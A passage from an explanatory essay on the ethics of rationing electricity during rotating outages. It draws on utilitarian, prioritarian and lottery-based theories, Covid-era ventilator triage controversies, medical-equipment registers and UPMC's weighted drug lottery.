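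Utilitarians can also count the effects of resentment. People who feel that the utility has singled them out may ignore requests to save electricity, tamper with their meters or move away. A program that left out these effects would underestimate the harm of singling out one district. But counting them protects people according to how angry they get. If people in C expect nothing better, or never learn that B has kept its power, they resent it less and the calculation gives less reason to spare them. A utilitarian can reply that such secrets usually come out, but it still seems odd that C's complaint should depend on anyone finding out.

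### Who bears the harm

Rawls's deeper objection was that utilitarians treat a society as if it were one person. I might sensibly accept a painful operation now to avoid worse pain later, since I am the one who benefits. But when a utility cuts power to B to spare C, nobody in B gets anything in return.

But that is true of every way of sharing a shortage. The town is 10 MW short, and any plan that spares one household leaves another without power. The utilitarian can at least tell the losers that somebody else would have lost more. The objection is stronger when their loss is large and the gains to others are small and widely spread, because then no single person would have lost more than they did.

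Minimising total harm also ignores how well or badly people's lives have gone overall. Suppose an outage would hurt two people equally, but one has been ill and poor for most of their life and the other has not. The total is the same whichever of them loses power, so a utilitarian has no reason to spare one rather than the other. Income weights don't change this, because once they have converted dollars into harm, each unit of harm counts the same no matter how badly off the person is.

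### Many small losses and one death

If the program adds up everyone's harm, enough small losses will outweigh a death. In an example from Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), electrical equipment has fallen on Jones, a worker in a television station, and is giving him painful shocks. His colleagues can free him only by taking a football match off the air for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching, but a utilitarian would first need to know how many there are.

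US government agencies value preventing one expected death at more than 10 million dollars. A household in C values an hour of power at 2.50 dollars. If we round the value of preventing a death to 10 million dollars, one death counts as much as four million households losing power for an hour.

The trade-off can arise in the town too. Suppose faults mean that only A or D can be switched off. Cutting A costs 200,000 dollars an hour. Cutting D costs 40,000 dollars an hour plus 10 million for each expected death among the 40 people there on oxygen. The program cuts D as long as the expected number of deaths is below 0.016 an hour, or a 1 in 2,500 chance of death for each person. It will therefore keep the shops open even if cutting D carries up to a 1.6% chance an hour of killing someone.

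Utilitarians point out that people make this kind of trade for themselves. A one in four million chance of dying is roughly the risk of a 20-mile drive in the United States, and many people would drive that far to avoid an evening without power. If all four million households would accept the risk, it is hard to see who has been wronged when someone in one of them dies. Large blackouts also kill people, through falls, failed traffic lights and generator fumes, so the allocator is usually weighing a death against other deaths as well as inconvenience.

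The driving argument works best when everyone shares the risk. In D, the risk falls on 40 people whom the utility could name, while the shopkeepers in A bear none. Harsanyi's chooser would accept the trade because they might turn out to be a shopkeeper, but the people on oxygen already know which position they are in.

Some philosophers reject adding up harms across people, even when lives are at stake on both sides. Others would add up only some harms. In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve argues that smaller harms can count against a large one only if they are close enough to it in seriousness. Enough people losing a leg might outweigh one death, but no number of missed football matches could. An allocator could follow this view by finding the most serious harm at stake, then excluding from the sum any harm that is trivial by comparison.

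The view is harder to apply to risks. An hour's outage on any feeder carries a tiny chance of killing someone. If any chance of death outranked every inconvenience, the program would not count household-hours at all. It would always cut power to the district with the lowest estimated risk, even if that risk was lower by only one in a billion.

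## Should people in greatest need come first?

If an outage would hurt two people equally, many of us would rather spare the one who has had the harder life. People usually express this by saying that the neediest should come first, which can mean at least three different rules.

### Three kinds of priority

A priority list, such as a critical-load list, ranks categories of users or patients and serves them in that order. It doesn't account for how badly off someone is within a category or how much the power would help them.

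In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit describes what he calls the Priority View, under which benefiting someone matters more the worse off that person is. The view does not sort people into categories of need, and a large benefit to someone well off can outweigh a small one to someone badly off.

Under the third rule, known as *maximin*, the allocator chooses the plan under which the worst-off person does best. The rule comes from Rawls, who argued that nobody deserves the talents or the family they were born with, so a society should allow inequalities only if they do the most for its least advantaged members. Rawls was judging people's prospects over a lifetime rather than their share of electricity on one evening.

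Suppose an allocator can supply only one of four households tonight. The levels in the table measure how well life is going for each household, and a one-point gain is an equally large benefit at any level.

| Household | Level without power | Gain from power | Gain in the square root of the level | Rule that chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich oxygen user with a good battery | 60 | 2 | 0.13 | Priority list |
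| Poor, lonely and very ill man | 10 | 1 | 0.15 | Maximin |
| Poor family with a baby | 20 | 6 | 0.63 | Priority View |
| Comfortable family with a full freezer | 80 | 10 | 0.54 | Utilitarian rule |

The square root is one way to turn Parfit's view into a formula, because it rises more slowly at higher levels. Parfit gives no formula and says we must judge how much extra weight the worse off should get. With the square root, the comfortable family would come first if its gain rose above 11.6 points.

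A utilitarian weights losses by income only to convert dollars into harm. Parfit's weights apply after that conversion, so the same harm counts for more in a poorer home.

Parfit also distinguishes priority from equality. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to accept that things get better in one way when the well off lose something and nobody gains. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. An optimizer that penalises inequality can level down too. In the town, a penalty on the gap between feeders blacked out the business district after the shortage was over. Priority weights would have kept the district's power on, because cutting it helped nobody. Engineers who want to protect the worse off should therefore give their losses more weight instead of penalising inequality.

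Parfit compares the worse off to people high on a mountain, who struggle to breathe whether or not anyone lives lower down. Buchak disagrees in *Relative Priority*, and gives people's good more weight because they are worse off than others. Her view needs less data in one respect, since a designer could weight households by rank without deciding how badly off each is in absolute terms.

### Worse off in what way, and when?

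Consider three people in the town. An 80-year-old retired lawyer in D has had a comfortable life and now depends on an oxygen machine. A 25-year-old woman in C has been poor and often ill since childhood but feels well this week. A man in B is dying of a painful cancer but needs nothing that runs on electricity.

The woman is probably the worst off over her whole life, and the man with cancer is the worst off tonight. But only the lawyer could die from an outage. Parfit distinguishes being worse off over a lifetime, being worse off at the time and having a more urgent need. He points out that putting urgent needs first can favour people who are better off overall. He doesn't find that absurd, but he doesn't count it as giving priority to the worse off.

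For an outage of an hour or two, the risk of death seems the most relevant measure. An hour of electricity can keep the lawyer alive but can't make up for the young woman's childhood. But a utilitarian would also protect the lawyer, because he has the most to lose. Priority to the worse off makes a difference mainly when losses are similar. With the British Treasury's income weights, for example, an hour's outage was almost equally bad for a household in B and one in C. If the two districts had the same number of households, a utilitarian would hardly mind which one lost power, whereas Parfit would spare C.

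When outcomes are uncertain, the designer also has to decide whether to apply the weights to people's expected levels or to the levels they actually end up with. Parfit (2012) discusses this choice in *Another defence of the priority view*. Suppose someone at level 50 has a 1% chance of dying, which would put them at 0. Their expected level is 49.5, and if the program takes the square root of that, the risk lowers the result by 0.035. If the program instead takes the square root of each possible outcome and then averages, the risk lowers the result by 0.071, about twice as much.

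### Why medicine uses several principles

*Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009), by Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel, considers eight principles: lottery, waiting list, sickest first, youngest first, most lives saved, best prognosis, usefulness to others and reward for past service. It concludes that no single one is enough. For instance, saving the most lives does not determine which of two patients should get a single ventilator that would save either. Youngest first, taken literally, would put a newborn ahead of a teenager.

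*How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* rejects two of its eight allocation principles outright: waiting lists and treating the sickest first. It argues that waiting lists favour well-off people and are open to corruption. It also argues that treating the sickest first ignores whether treatment will work, and favours today's sickest patients over people who might be even worse off later. The paper proposes a "complete lives system", which gives most priority to adolescents and young adults, and combines this with prognosis, the number of lives saved, lotteries and, in some emergencies, usefulness.

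Emanuel and other colleagues adapted these ideas for Covid-19 in 2020. Their four values were maximising benefits, treating people equally, rewarding usefulness and giving priority to the worst off. The worst off could mean the sickest patients or the youngest, as *Model for ethical triaging of electroconvulsive therapy patients during the COVID-19 pandemic* points out. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic* adds that maximising benefits could mean saving the most lives or the most years of life. Hospitals that adopted all four values still had to choose between these meanings.

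### The ventilator scores of 2020

Most American protocols made that choice with a score called SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment). *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* lists its six components: blood pressure, oxygen in the blood, a kidney test, a liver test, platelet count and consciousness. Each is scored from zero to four, for a maximum of 24, and a higher total means a greater chance of dying. Among patients who needed a ventilator, the protocols put those with the lowest scores first, which is close to the reverse of treating the sickest first.

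A model policy from the University of Pittsburgh, which many hospitals copied, converted SOFA scores into one to four points. It added two points for a serious long-term illness and four for one likely to cause death within a year. For example, a 30-year-old with a SOFA score of 9 and no other illness gets three points. A 65-year-old with a SOFA score of 5 gets one point, plus two for heart failure. They tie, so the policy gives the ventilator to the younger patient. Having had less of one's life is one way of being worse off, and the policy considered it only to break ties. It settled any remaining ties by lottery.

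Some protocols also gave priority to health workers. *Ethical factors determining ECMO allocation during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that Emanuel and colleagues recommended this because such workers help to save others. One objection is that a nurse ill enough to need a ventilator is unlikely to return to work before the surge ends. A better argument may be that staff will take more risks if they know the hospital will look after them. But hospitals and doctors wrote many of these rules, so they had a conflict of interest.

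### Complaints about disability

Disability groups complained to the civil rights office of the US health department, HHS, that some of these plans were illegal. Alabama still had old criteria on some of its web pages that could have ruled out older people automatically, according to HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020). Bloomberg Law's *Pennsylvania Reverses Guidance on Disability Care During Covid-19* reports that Pennsylvania had listed specific disabilities that would lower people's priority. In Tennessee, the complainants believed the plan would deny ventilators to people with conditions including dementia, brain injury and advanced neuromuscular disease, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *OCR resolves complaint with Tennessee following revision to crisis standards of care* (2020).

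Advocates also objected that SOFA itself misjudges disabled people who are otherwise healthy and likely to survive (JD Supra, 2020). For example, its test of consciousness includes a mark for speech, so someone who is fully alert but has never been able to speak scores 11 out of 15. That adds two points to their SOFA score even when they aren't ill.

All these states changed or withdrew their rules in 2020, and so did Utah. Tennessee and Utah told hospitals to adjust the score where a disability distorts it, to stop counting how long a patient would need a machine, and to let patients keep ventilators they had brought from home. Utah also stopped counting long-term life expectancy. Network for Public Health Law's *Legal Issues Underlying Key Decisions Regarding Scarce Resources* (2021) lists similar federal action in Arizona in 2021. In 2024 the department issued a regulation that forbids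 hospitals that receive its funds from denying treatment because they think a disabled person's life is worth less.

These changes mostly narrowed the forecast to whether a patient would survive the present illness. That is fairer to people with shorter life expectancies, but it may save fewer years of life. A score based only on short-term survival gives the same rank to a patient with a year to live and one with forty if both are equally likely to leave hospital.

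### Race and the SOFA score

Several research teams studied how the scores would have affected Black patients. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* covers 498 intensive-care patients whom hospital staff scored during a Covid surge in case they had to ration care. About 15% of Black patients fell into the lowest priority group, compared with 8% of other patients. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* compared 617 Black, 645 Hispanic and 1,058 white patients at five hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Black patients were more likely than white patients to have a SOFA score of 6 or more, but Hispanic patients were not.

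*The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* found higher scores among Black patients but no significant difference in intensive-care admissions or deaths in hospital. That suggests the score exaggerated their risk. If Black patients instead scored higher because they arrived at hospital sicker, the score would be accurate, and saving the most lives would conflict with not adding to an existing disadvantage.

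In *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (2021), Ashana and colleagues compared predicted with actual deaths among more than 100,000 patients. SOFA overestimated the risk of death for Black patients, and 9.4% of them would have wrongly lost the highest priority. Leaving out the kidney test reduced the error. A rule with this fault fails by its own standard because it turns away people it was meant to save.

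Douglas White and Bernard Lo, who had developed the Pittsburgh policy, proposed a larger change in *Mitigating Inequities and Saving Lives with ICU Triage during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021). They would improve the scores of patients from deprived areas and stop counting long-term life expectancy. This gives some weight to a hard life without letting it override the chance of survival. It is much closer to Parfit's view than a tie-breaker is.

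### Forty people on oxygen

The obvious way to put need first in the town is to exempt D's feeder, where 40 people use oxygen machines. If each lives in a separate household, the exemption also covers 4,960 households that have no such need. The other three feeders then share the four hours of outages, so each is off for 80 minutes instead of 60. Together, the 12,000 households in B and C lose an extra 4,000 household-hours of power, or 100 for each oxygen user protected.

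The utility could also protect the 40 by giving each of them a battery and keeping D on the rota. Or, if every home in D has a smart meter with a remote switch, it could disconnect the other homes and leave those 40 on.

| Plan | A, B and C off (minutes) | Most of D off (minutes) | Oxygen users | Outage cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate all four feeders | 60 | 60 | No power for an hour | 320,000 |
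| Exempt D | 80 | 0 | On the grid | 373,000 |
| Rotate, with batteries | 60 | 60 | On battery for an hour | 320,000, plus batteries |
| Rotate, switching D by smart meter | 60 | 60 | On the grid | About 320,000, plus equipment |

Exempting D adds about 53,000 dollars to the cost of each shortage. If a suitable battery costs 1,500 dollars, 40 of them cost 60,000, less than exempting D for two shortages. Batteries also help when a storm brings down the line, which an exemption cannot prevent. But a home oxygen machine uses roughly 350 watts, so running one for 42 hours, the average time Texans went without power in 2021, would take nearly 15 kilowatt-hours, far more than a small battery holds. Batteries suit short rotating outages. In a long outage, the utility or the emergency services would need to bring oxygen cylinders or move people somewhere with power.

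With smart meters, the utility could leave just the 40 homes on. They would draw about 0.08 MW of D's 10 MW, so this would hardly affect anyone else. But the utility would have to send thousands of commands and confirm that they worked, which is possible with hours of warning but not when the frequency is falling fast. It would also have to know which 40 homes to leave on.

### Who is on the register?

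*Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* (Dominianni, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) reports a telephone survey of 887 adults in late 2016. In 77 households somebody depended on electric medical equipment, and only 40% of those households said that the person was on a utility's register. The sample is small and only 12% of the people sampled responded, so the true share could be quite different. If the town's register of 40 people were equally incomplete, about 100 people in the town would depend on such equipment, and about 60 of them would be unregistered. Any of those 60 who lived in B or C would be without power for longer because the utility had exempted D.

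Many people don't know they can register. Escalent's *Helping a large electric utility boost enrollment in a life-saving program*, a consultancy's account of its own work, found that two-thirds of one utility's medically qualified customers had never heard of its programme. *Keeping the power on to home medical devices* suggests that others may not bother because they have equipment on loan for only a few days. Companies also make mistakes. In July 2026, the state of Victoria fined EnergyAustralia 276,626 dollars over alleged failures to register eligible customers properly, according to the Essential Services Commission's *EnergyAustralia fined for failing to register life support customers*.

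Registers also contain people who no longer need help. Australia has more than 225,000 customers registered for life support, 70,000 of them without medical confirmation, according to *Improving life support processes* (2026), a decision by the AEMC, which makes the national energy rules. Some of the 70,000 may have had trouble getting to a doctor. But Victorian officials say many people they contact during long outages have moved, stopped using the equipment or made other arrangements. The Essential Services Commission's *Better Protections for Life Support Customers in Victoria* (2026) partly blames the penalties for wrongly removing someone, which make electricity retailers reluctant to remove anyone.

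Both commissions have favoured adding a mark to the register for people whom a long outage could kill or permanently injure, if a doctor confirms the risk. The mark carries no extra legal protection and is meant to help with planning and emergency response. The Victorian commission also considered recording how many hours each person could last without power, which is much closer to what an allocator needs. The Australian Medical Association said doctors could not reasonably estimate this, since it depends on the weather and on what other help is available. For short outages, a utility could instead ask how long the backup battery or oxygen cylinder lasts, which is easier to answer and doesn't require a doctor.

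### How far should priority go?

Considering only the worst off puts no limit on how much one person can claim. In the table of four households, maximin gives the power to the very ill man, who gains one point, and would still do so if the family with the baby stood to gain 50. In a hospital, a patient whom treatment barely helps could take up resources that would cure many others.

Parfit's view avoids this by giving the worse off only limited extra weight. In the town, exempting D costs an extra 1,333 dollars per oxygen user, so it is worthwhile only if sparing one of them an hour without power counts for at least that much, or 167 times what an average household in D would pay. If preventing a death is worth 10 million dollars, 1,333 dollars corresponds to a 1 in 7,500 chance that the hour would kill the user. A smaller risk could still justify batteries, which cost less over several shortages.

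A threshold is another way to set a limit. The utility could guarantee everyone on the register two hours of backup power before it considered anyone else's convenience, and then minimise total harm. *Beyond Individual Triage*, which is about sharing ventilators between regions, reverses this order. It would first find the distribution that saves the most lives, and then allow departures from it for fairness, with the resulting loss of life stated openly. Both approaches still require someone to pick a number, but they make it harder for one claim to override all the others.

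Categories also tend to grow, as California's list of exempt hospitals did. In the town, a second exempt feeder would raise the others' share of the outage from 80 minutes to 120, and a third would leave one district off for all four hours. Each group seeking an exemption can say it adds only a little to everyone else's burden, but each exemption adds more than the last. A ceiling on the total, like California's, at least makes new applicants compete with groups that are already exempt.

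Lobbyists are not the only people who want wider categories. The electricity companies behind the Australian changes had proposed separating "critical" from "assistive" equipment. Energy Consumers Australia (2026) objected that the same machine can be a convenience for one person and essential for another, and that people in the lower category might come to be seen as less deserving. Both commissions dropped the idea. The objection is a good reason to assess people instead of machines, but it doesn't help an operator who has too little power for everyone on the register.

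Priority also gives people a reason to exaggerate their need. In California, registering as a medical user brings cheaper energy, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Medical Baseline*. In Victoria, registration stops a retailer from cutting off a household that hasn't paid its bills. In its review of the national rules, AEMC judged that incorrect registration did not appear to be widespread. Growth in registrations is little evidence of misuse, since it could also reflect better awareness and wider eligibility, as Energy Consumers Australia's *Submission to Review of life support protections* (2026) points out. Origin, an energy retailer, told AEMC that doctors might also mark a condition as life-threatening whenever they were unsure.

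Stricter checks would catch some false claims, but they would also remove people who are too ill or too poor to keep seeing a doctor. A utility could weaken the incentive to make false claims by separating the benefits, so that a discount or protection from debt collection didn't come with priority in a blackout. Batteries also help, because someone with no medical need has little to gain from a battery that runs an oxygen machine for an hour or two, but much to gain from a feeder that never goes off.

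## Should chance or rotation decide?

When a register or an exemption determines who keeps power, people have a reason to lobby for a place on it or exaggerate their need. A lottery removes that reason. Elster (1987), in *Taming Chance*, counts this among the main arguments for drawing lots, since applicants can't improve their odds and officials can't sell favours. He also recommends a lottery when nobody can tell whose claim is stronger, or when finding out isn't worth the effort. Some philosophers go further and think people have a right to a chance even when other criteria would settle the matter.

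### A coin toss between one person and five

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines that he owns a supply of a drug and that six strangers will die without it. One needs all of it, and the other five need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each person a 50% chance of survival, and he would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

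Taurek thinks that anyone who says five deaths are worse than one has to explain for whom they are worse. For the one person, his own death is worse. Each of the five would lose his own life, and that loss is no bigger because four others die too, so nobody suffers a loss five times as large. Taurek would save five valuable objects from a fire before one because objects matter to him for their value, whereas people matter to him because of what they themselves have to lose.

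The drug is private property, and Taurek reasons differently about shared resources. A Coast Guard captain can evacuate either a large group at the north end of a volcanic island or a small group at the south end first. The islanders, who own the ship together, might agree in advance to save the larger group, because that gives the best chance to anyone who doesn't know where they will be. But if most islanders live permanently in the north, the southerners know they would always come second. Taurek thinks they could fairly insist on a more equal policy, a smaller contribution or some compensation.

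A power grid is more like the ship than the drug, because its customers pay for it together. In the invented town, households stay on the same feeder from one shortage to the next. B, the rich suburb, has 4,000 households and C, the poor district, has 8,000, so a rule that counts households will cut B every time it has to choose between them, which puts B's residents in the southerners' position. But someone who agrees to a hospital's ventilator policy years before falling ill can't tell which side of the choice they will be on, so even on Taurek's terms, a rule that saves the most lives is easier to accept for ventilators.

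### Do the numbers count?

Taurek assumes that a stranger may do whatever the person affected may do, so if a man may keep his own arm instead of saving someone's life, a third party may save the man's arm instead. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, argues that being a third party makes a difference. We allow the man to favour his arm because it is his, and a stranger does not have that reason. Parfit also thinks that we give everyone equal weight by saving the larger group, because if each person counts for one, more people count for more.

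Scanlon, who refuses to add up harms, agrees that numbers can matter. Suppose a doctor can save only one of two patients and is about to toss a coin. Then a third patient arrives, and the doctor can save either the first patient or the other two. If the doctor tosses the coin anyway, the third patient's life has made no difference to the decision. Scanlon would let the extra person break the tie, although a lottery that gave the pair better odds would also give the third patient's life some weight.

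*Don't Count on Taurek* argues that ignoring how many people each option saves leads to inconsistent choices. Suppose a doctor can save one person, five others, or those five plus a sixth. Saving the six is clearly better than saving the five, since nobody loses by it. But a doctor who is indifferent between the one person and either group could switch from saving the six to saving the one, and then to saving the five, letting the sixth person die without benefit to anyone. Taurek could refuse the second switch, but then what the doctor may do would depend on which option came first.

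*Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* takes a middle position, in which numbers count but tossing a coin can sometimes matter more. Its example is a choice between a group of 1,000,000 and one of 1,000,001. This position is useful for choosing which feeder to black out, since feeders may differ by only a few dozen households. It would be harsh to black out the same 4,990 households in every shortage because another feeder serves 5,000, especially as the utility's count is probably off by more than ten.

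### What a chance is worth

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised a related objection to Harsanyi's argument for minimising total harm. Suppose two patients need the last ventilator and would benefit equally. A doctor could give it to the first outright or toss a coin. One patient dies either way, so the expected harm is the same and the two options are equally good under Harsanyi's theory. Diamond preferred the coin toss because it gives the second patient "a fair shake".

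Harsanyi answered that a lottery doesn't make the result any more equal. Segal summarises the reply in *Randomization and Fairness* as saying that one person still ends up with the good and the other with nothing. Diamond's defenders can say that having had no chance is itself a wrong that remains after the result is known.

The disagreement affects how an engineer writes the objective function. An optimizer that scores final outcomes never needs to draw lots, because the expected score of a lottery is an average of the scores of the plans in it, and an average can't beat the best of them. To make the program prefer a lottery, the designer has to score people's chances. A simple version of a formula that Larry Epstein and Segal proposed in the 1990s would do this:

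minimise p₁² + p₂²

where p₁ is the first patient's chance of going without the ventilator and p₂ is the second's. Giving it to the first patient outright scores 0 + 1 = 1. Tossing a coin scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the program tosses.

Once the coin has landed, though, the loser's chance of going without is 1 and the score is back to 1. A program that recalculates the score at that point will keep tossing, so the programmer has to make the first draw final. People can also be tempted to reopen the decision. Elster remarks that equal chances may seem acceptable while the coin is in the air, but that once it lands the loser may protest that nobody gave them a fair hearing.

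### Fairness as satisfying claims

In *Fairness* (1990), the philosopher John Broome distinguishes a claim from other reasons for giving someone a good. A claim is a duty owed to that person in particular. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so two people with equal claims to a divisible good should get equal shares. If the good cannot be divided, one of them will go without despite an equal claim, which is unfair. A lottery is a second-best solution that reduces the unfairness by giving each of them at least a chance, in proportion to their claims if those are unequal.

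*Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as holding that people with equal claims have "been treated with perfect fairness" if they all get the same amount, however little. On that view, blacking out the whole town all evening would be perfectly fair. Broome can still object to the blackout, because he thinks we must weigh fairness against how much good a plan does. If he is right about claims, a utility usually doesn't have to accept a less fair option, as a hospital with one ventilator does, because it can divide an evening's electricity by the hour.

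Elster tests Broome's proposal on a case with ten kidneys and twenty patients. Ten of the patients are old and would live five years with a transplant, and ten are young and would live twenty. If the odds are proportional to the years gained, each old patient has a 1 in 5 chance and each young one a 4 in 5 chance. By bad luck, most of the kidneys could go to the old. The hospital could prevent this by holding separate draws, with two kidneys for the old and eight for the young. Even so, Elster tentatively rejects the proposal. Once a society has decided that need should settle the matter, he finds it perverse to turn away very needy patients and treat others who need the kidney much less.

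That objection is convincing when patients' claims are far apart and the hospital can measure them, but much weaker when the claims are close. The survival predictions behind Britain's liver scores, for instance, are too rough to separate patients with nearly equal scores, so a lottery among them would probably lose few days of life.

### Drawing one household

Weighted odds can also reflect how many people are on each side. Jens Timmermann's *The individualist lottery* (2004) proposes a way to get such odds without adding up people's claims. A rescuer draws one person's name, saves that person, and then saves anyone else within reach. If one person is on one side and five are on the other, the five have a 5 in 6 chance of rescue, because five of the six names are theirs.

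Suppose the town's utility has to cut power to either district B or district C for four hours, and the outage would harm every household equally. The utility picks one of the 12,000 households at random and keeps that household's district on. C has 8,000 of the households, so it stays on with probability two-thirds.

| Rule | Chance that B stays on | Chance that C stays on | Expected household-hours lost |
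|---|---|---|---|
| Spare the larger district | 0 | 1 | 16,000 |
| Draw one household | 1/3 | 2/3 | 21,333 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 24,000 |

Compared with always cutting B, the household lottery adds an average of 5,333 household-hours without power, but it gives B's residents a chance of keeping theirs. Taurek might object that a household in C is twice as likely to keep its power as one in B. Timmermann can reply that the utility is equally likely to draw any household, and that those in C have more neighbours whose selection would also keep their power on. Someone who thinks numbers count will dislike the one-in-three chance that 8,000 households lose power to spare 4,000. Extra losses are much harder to accept when lives are at stake, since the lottery between one person and five lets the five die one time in six.

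Instead of holding a lottery, the utility could cut power to B for two hours and 40 minutes and to C for one hour and 20 minutes. Every household would then lose power for exactly the time it would have lost on average in the lottery.

### One long outage or four short ones

Whether sharing the time is better than drawing lots depends on how harm grows as an outage goes on. Suppose the utility can either draw one of the four feeders, with equal odds, and cut it for all four hours, or cut each feeder for an hour. Suppose also that an outage of t hours does tᵏ times as much harm as an outage of one hour. Cutting each of the four feeders for an hour costs 320,000 dollars in total. The lottery gives each feeder a one in four chance of 4ᵏ times its hourly cost, so its expected cost is

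320,000 × 4ᵏ ÷ 4

| How harm grows | k | Lottery (expected dollars) | Rotation (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for any length of outage | 0 | 80,000 | 320,000 |
| Evenly with time | 1 | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| With the square of time | 2 | 1,280,000 | 320,000 |

A factory that loses a batch whenever its power fails is close to the first row. Homes are probably closer to the last row, which favours rotation in most residential areas.

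Which plan is safer also depends on how long batteries last. If the oxygen users in D, the middle-income district, have two-hour batteries, rotation is safe for all of them, but the lottery has a one in four chance of leaving them without power for two hours after the batteries run out. If the batteries last only half an hour, rotation is more dangerous. For example, if B and C also had 40 oxygen users each, rotation would run down all 120 batteries, compared with an average of 30 under the lottery.

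A simple lottery looks worse when shortages repeat, because luck doesn't even out quickly. If the utility makes a new random draw from all four feeders in each of ten shortages, there is about a 31% chance that some feeder loses power in at least five of them. Rotation avoids this only if the utility keeps track of whose turn it is. A two-hour shortage reaches only two feeders, so a program that always starts with A would rarely get to D. Britain's alphabetical rota solves this problem by resuming where it stopped.

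The utility can also combine the two methods by shuffling the four feeders, working through that order until each has had its turn, and shuffling again. Chance then decides which feeder goes first, and no feeder gets a second turn before the others have had one.

Outages of equal length can still burden people unequally. An hour without power at six in the evening disrupts more dinners than an hour at three in the morning, and an hour in A affects no homes. A fixed order could give C the evening slot every time. Shuffling the hours helps with that, but it doesn't help a household that suffers more than its neighbours from any outage. Rotation only shares out time, so the utility still has to deal with medical need separately.

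### A lottery for a Covid drug

Hospitals have used lotteries too. In December 2021, Pennsylvania's health department told UPMC, a system of 35 hospitals, to expect 450 courses of an antibody drug for people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines. More than 200,000 UPMC patients might have qualified. McCreary, Essien and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody*, describe the lottery UPMC used to allocate the drug.

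UPMC first limited the draw to the 10,834 patients with the weakest immune systems. It found them by searching medical records, so nobody needed a well-connected doctor to get in. Each patient got one entry, and the 1,800 who lived in the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods got a second. UPMC measured disadvantage with an index of income, schooling, jobs and housing. State guidelines ruled out using race directly. A patient with one entry had roughly a 3.6% chance of an offer, and a patient with two had about 7%. Without the weighting, every patient would have had a 4.2% chance.

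The draw worked as planned. People from disadvantaged neighbourhoods made up 29% of those selected, compared with 17% in simulations of an unweighted lottery. Black people made up 9%, compared with 7% in the simulations.

But only 125 of the 450 people selected received the drug. Many declined it, and others didn't answer the phone or turned out to be ineligible. Only 3 of the 41 Black patients selected got the drug, compared with 118 of the 402 white patients. Black patients made up 7% of the people in the lottery but 2% of those treated in the first round. Some had declined, which was their right, but staff had also failed to reach a larger share of them. People in disadvantaged neighbourhoods as a whole, however, were twice as likely as other patients in the lottery to receive the drug.

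New supplies arrived about every two weeks, and UPMC eventually offered the drug to everyone in this group. Chance therefore determined who was offered it first, much as in a rota with a random order.

The usual alternative to a lottery is a less formal method, such as filling requests as they come or serving whoever arrives first. *Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation* covers 33 US states that published their rules for the antiviral drug, some of which supplied hospitals in these ways. UPMC's committee had rejected first come, first served because it would favour patients who already had good access to care.

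Public support for lotteries appears to be low. In *Lottery or Triage?*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 vaccines. Half the respondents read that the clinic would draw names from a container, and the other half that independent doctors would choose the nurses who would benefit most. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the doctors' choice, which scored higher in every country. However, the doctors in the question had full medical histories and no ties to the clinic, and real committees often have neither advantage. The researchers also did not ask about a lottery among nurses whom the doctors couldn't rank by expected benefit, which is the use most advocates of lotteries propose.

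### Splitting the supply into pools

A weighted lottery improves a group's odds but doesn't guarantee it a share of the supply. Three economists who worked on the UPMC study, Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver, have also developed *reserve systems*, which do. The hospital divides its supply into pools and fills each one by a different rule. It might give 60 of 100 courses to the patients with the most to gain, keep 20 for disadvantaged neighbourhoods, and draw lots for the rest. Britain's scheme has a small reserve of this kind, which sets aside one liver in ten for less common conditions.

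A committee that divides courses of treatment into separate pools has to decide only how many go into each. It doesn't have to put every value on one scale, for example by deciding how many points of medical need equal living in a poor neighbourhood. The division is still a judgement about values, but an ordinary person can understand it and argue about it.

The order in which the hospital fills the pools can matter as much as their sizes. Suppose it ranks patients by medical risk and has 100 courses, 80 open to everyone and 20 reserved for disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Of the 100 patients at highest risk, 20 live in those neighbourhoods, and 16 of the 20 are in the top 80. If the hospital fills the reserved pool first, those 20 patients use it up and the open pool goes to the other 80, so the same 100 people get a course as would with no reserve. If it fills the open pool first, 16 disadvantaged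 patients get a course from it and 20 more get one from the reserve, 36 in all. Pathak, Sönmez and others had found the same effect in Boston's schools, where reserving half the places for children who lived nearby had made little difference.

### A draw that people can check

Losing a fair lottery feels the same as losing a rigged one. Elster points out that people are bad at judging randomness from results, because they expect chance to spread outcomes evenly and mistake ordinary clusters for a pattern. If the town's utility draws feeder C three times running, residents may suspect a fix, although the first three draws will all pick the same feeder one time in 16. The results alone can't prove whether the lottery is fair, so the utility has to let people check the procedure.

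Honest officials get draws wrong too. Elster reports that the 1940 US military draft lottery used 9,000 numbers, and none of the first 2,400 drawn fell between 300 and 600, which is practically impossible by chance. The list can also be faulty. Atlantic City once chose jurors from a list of about 180,000 names for 130,000 people, so almost 40% of those people had double the chance of being picked. A hospital would make the same mistake if it drew from a list that had two records for the same patient.

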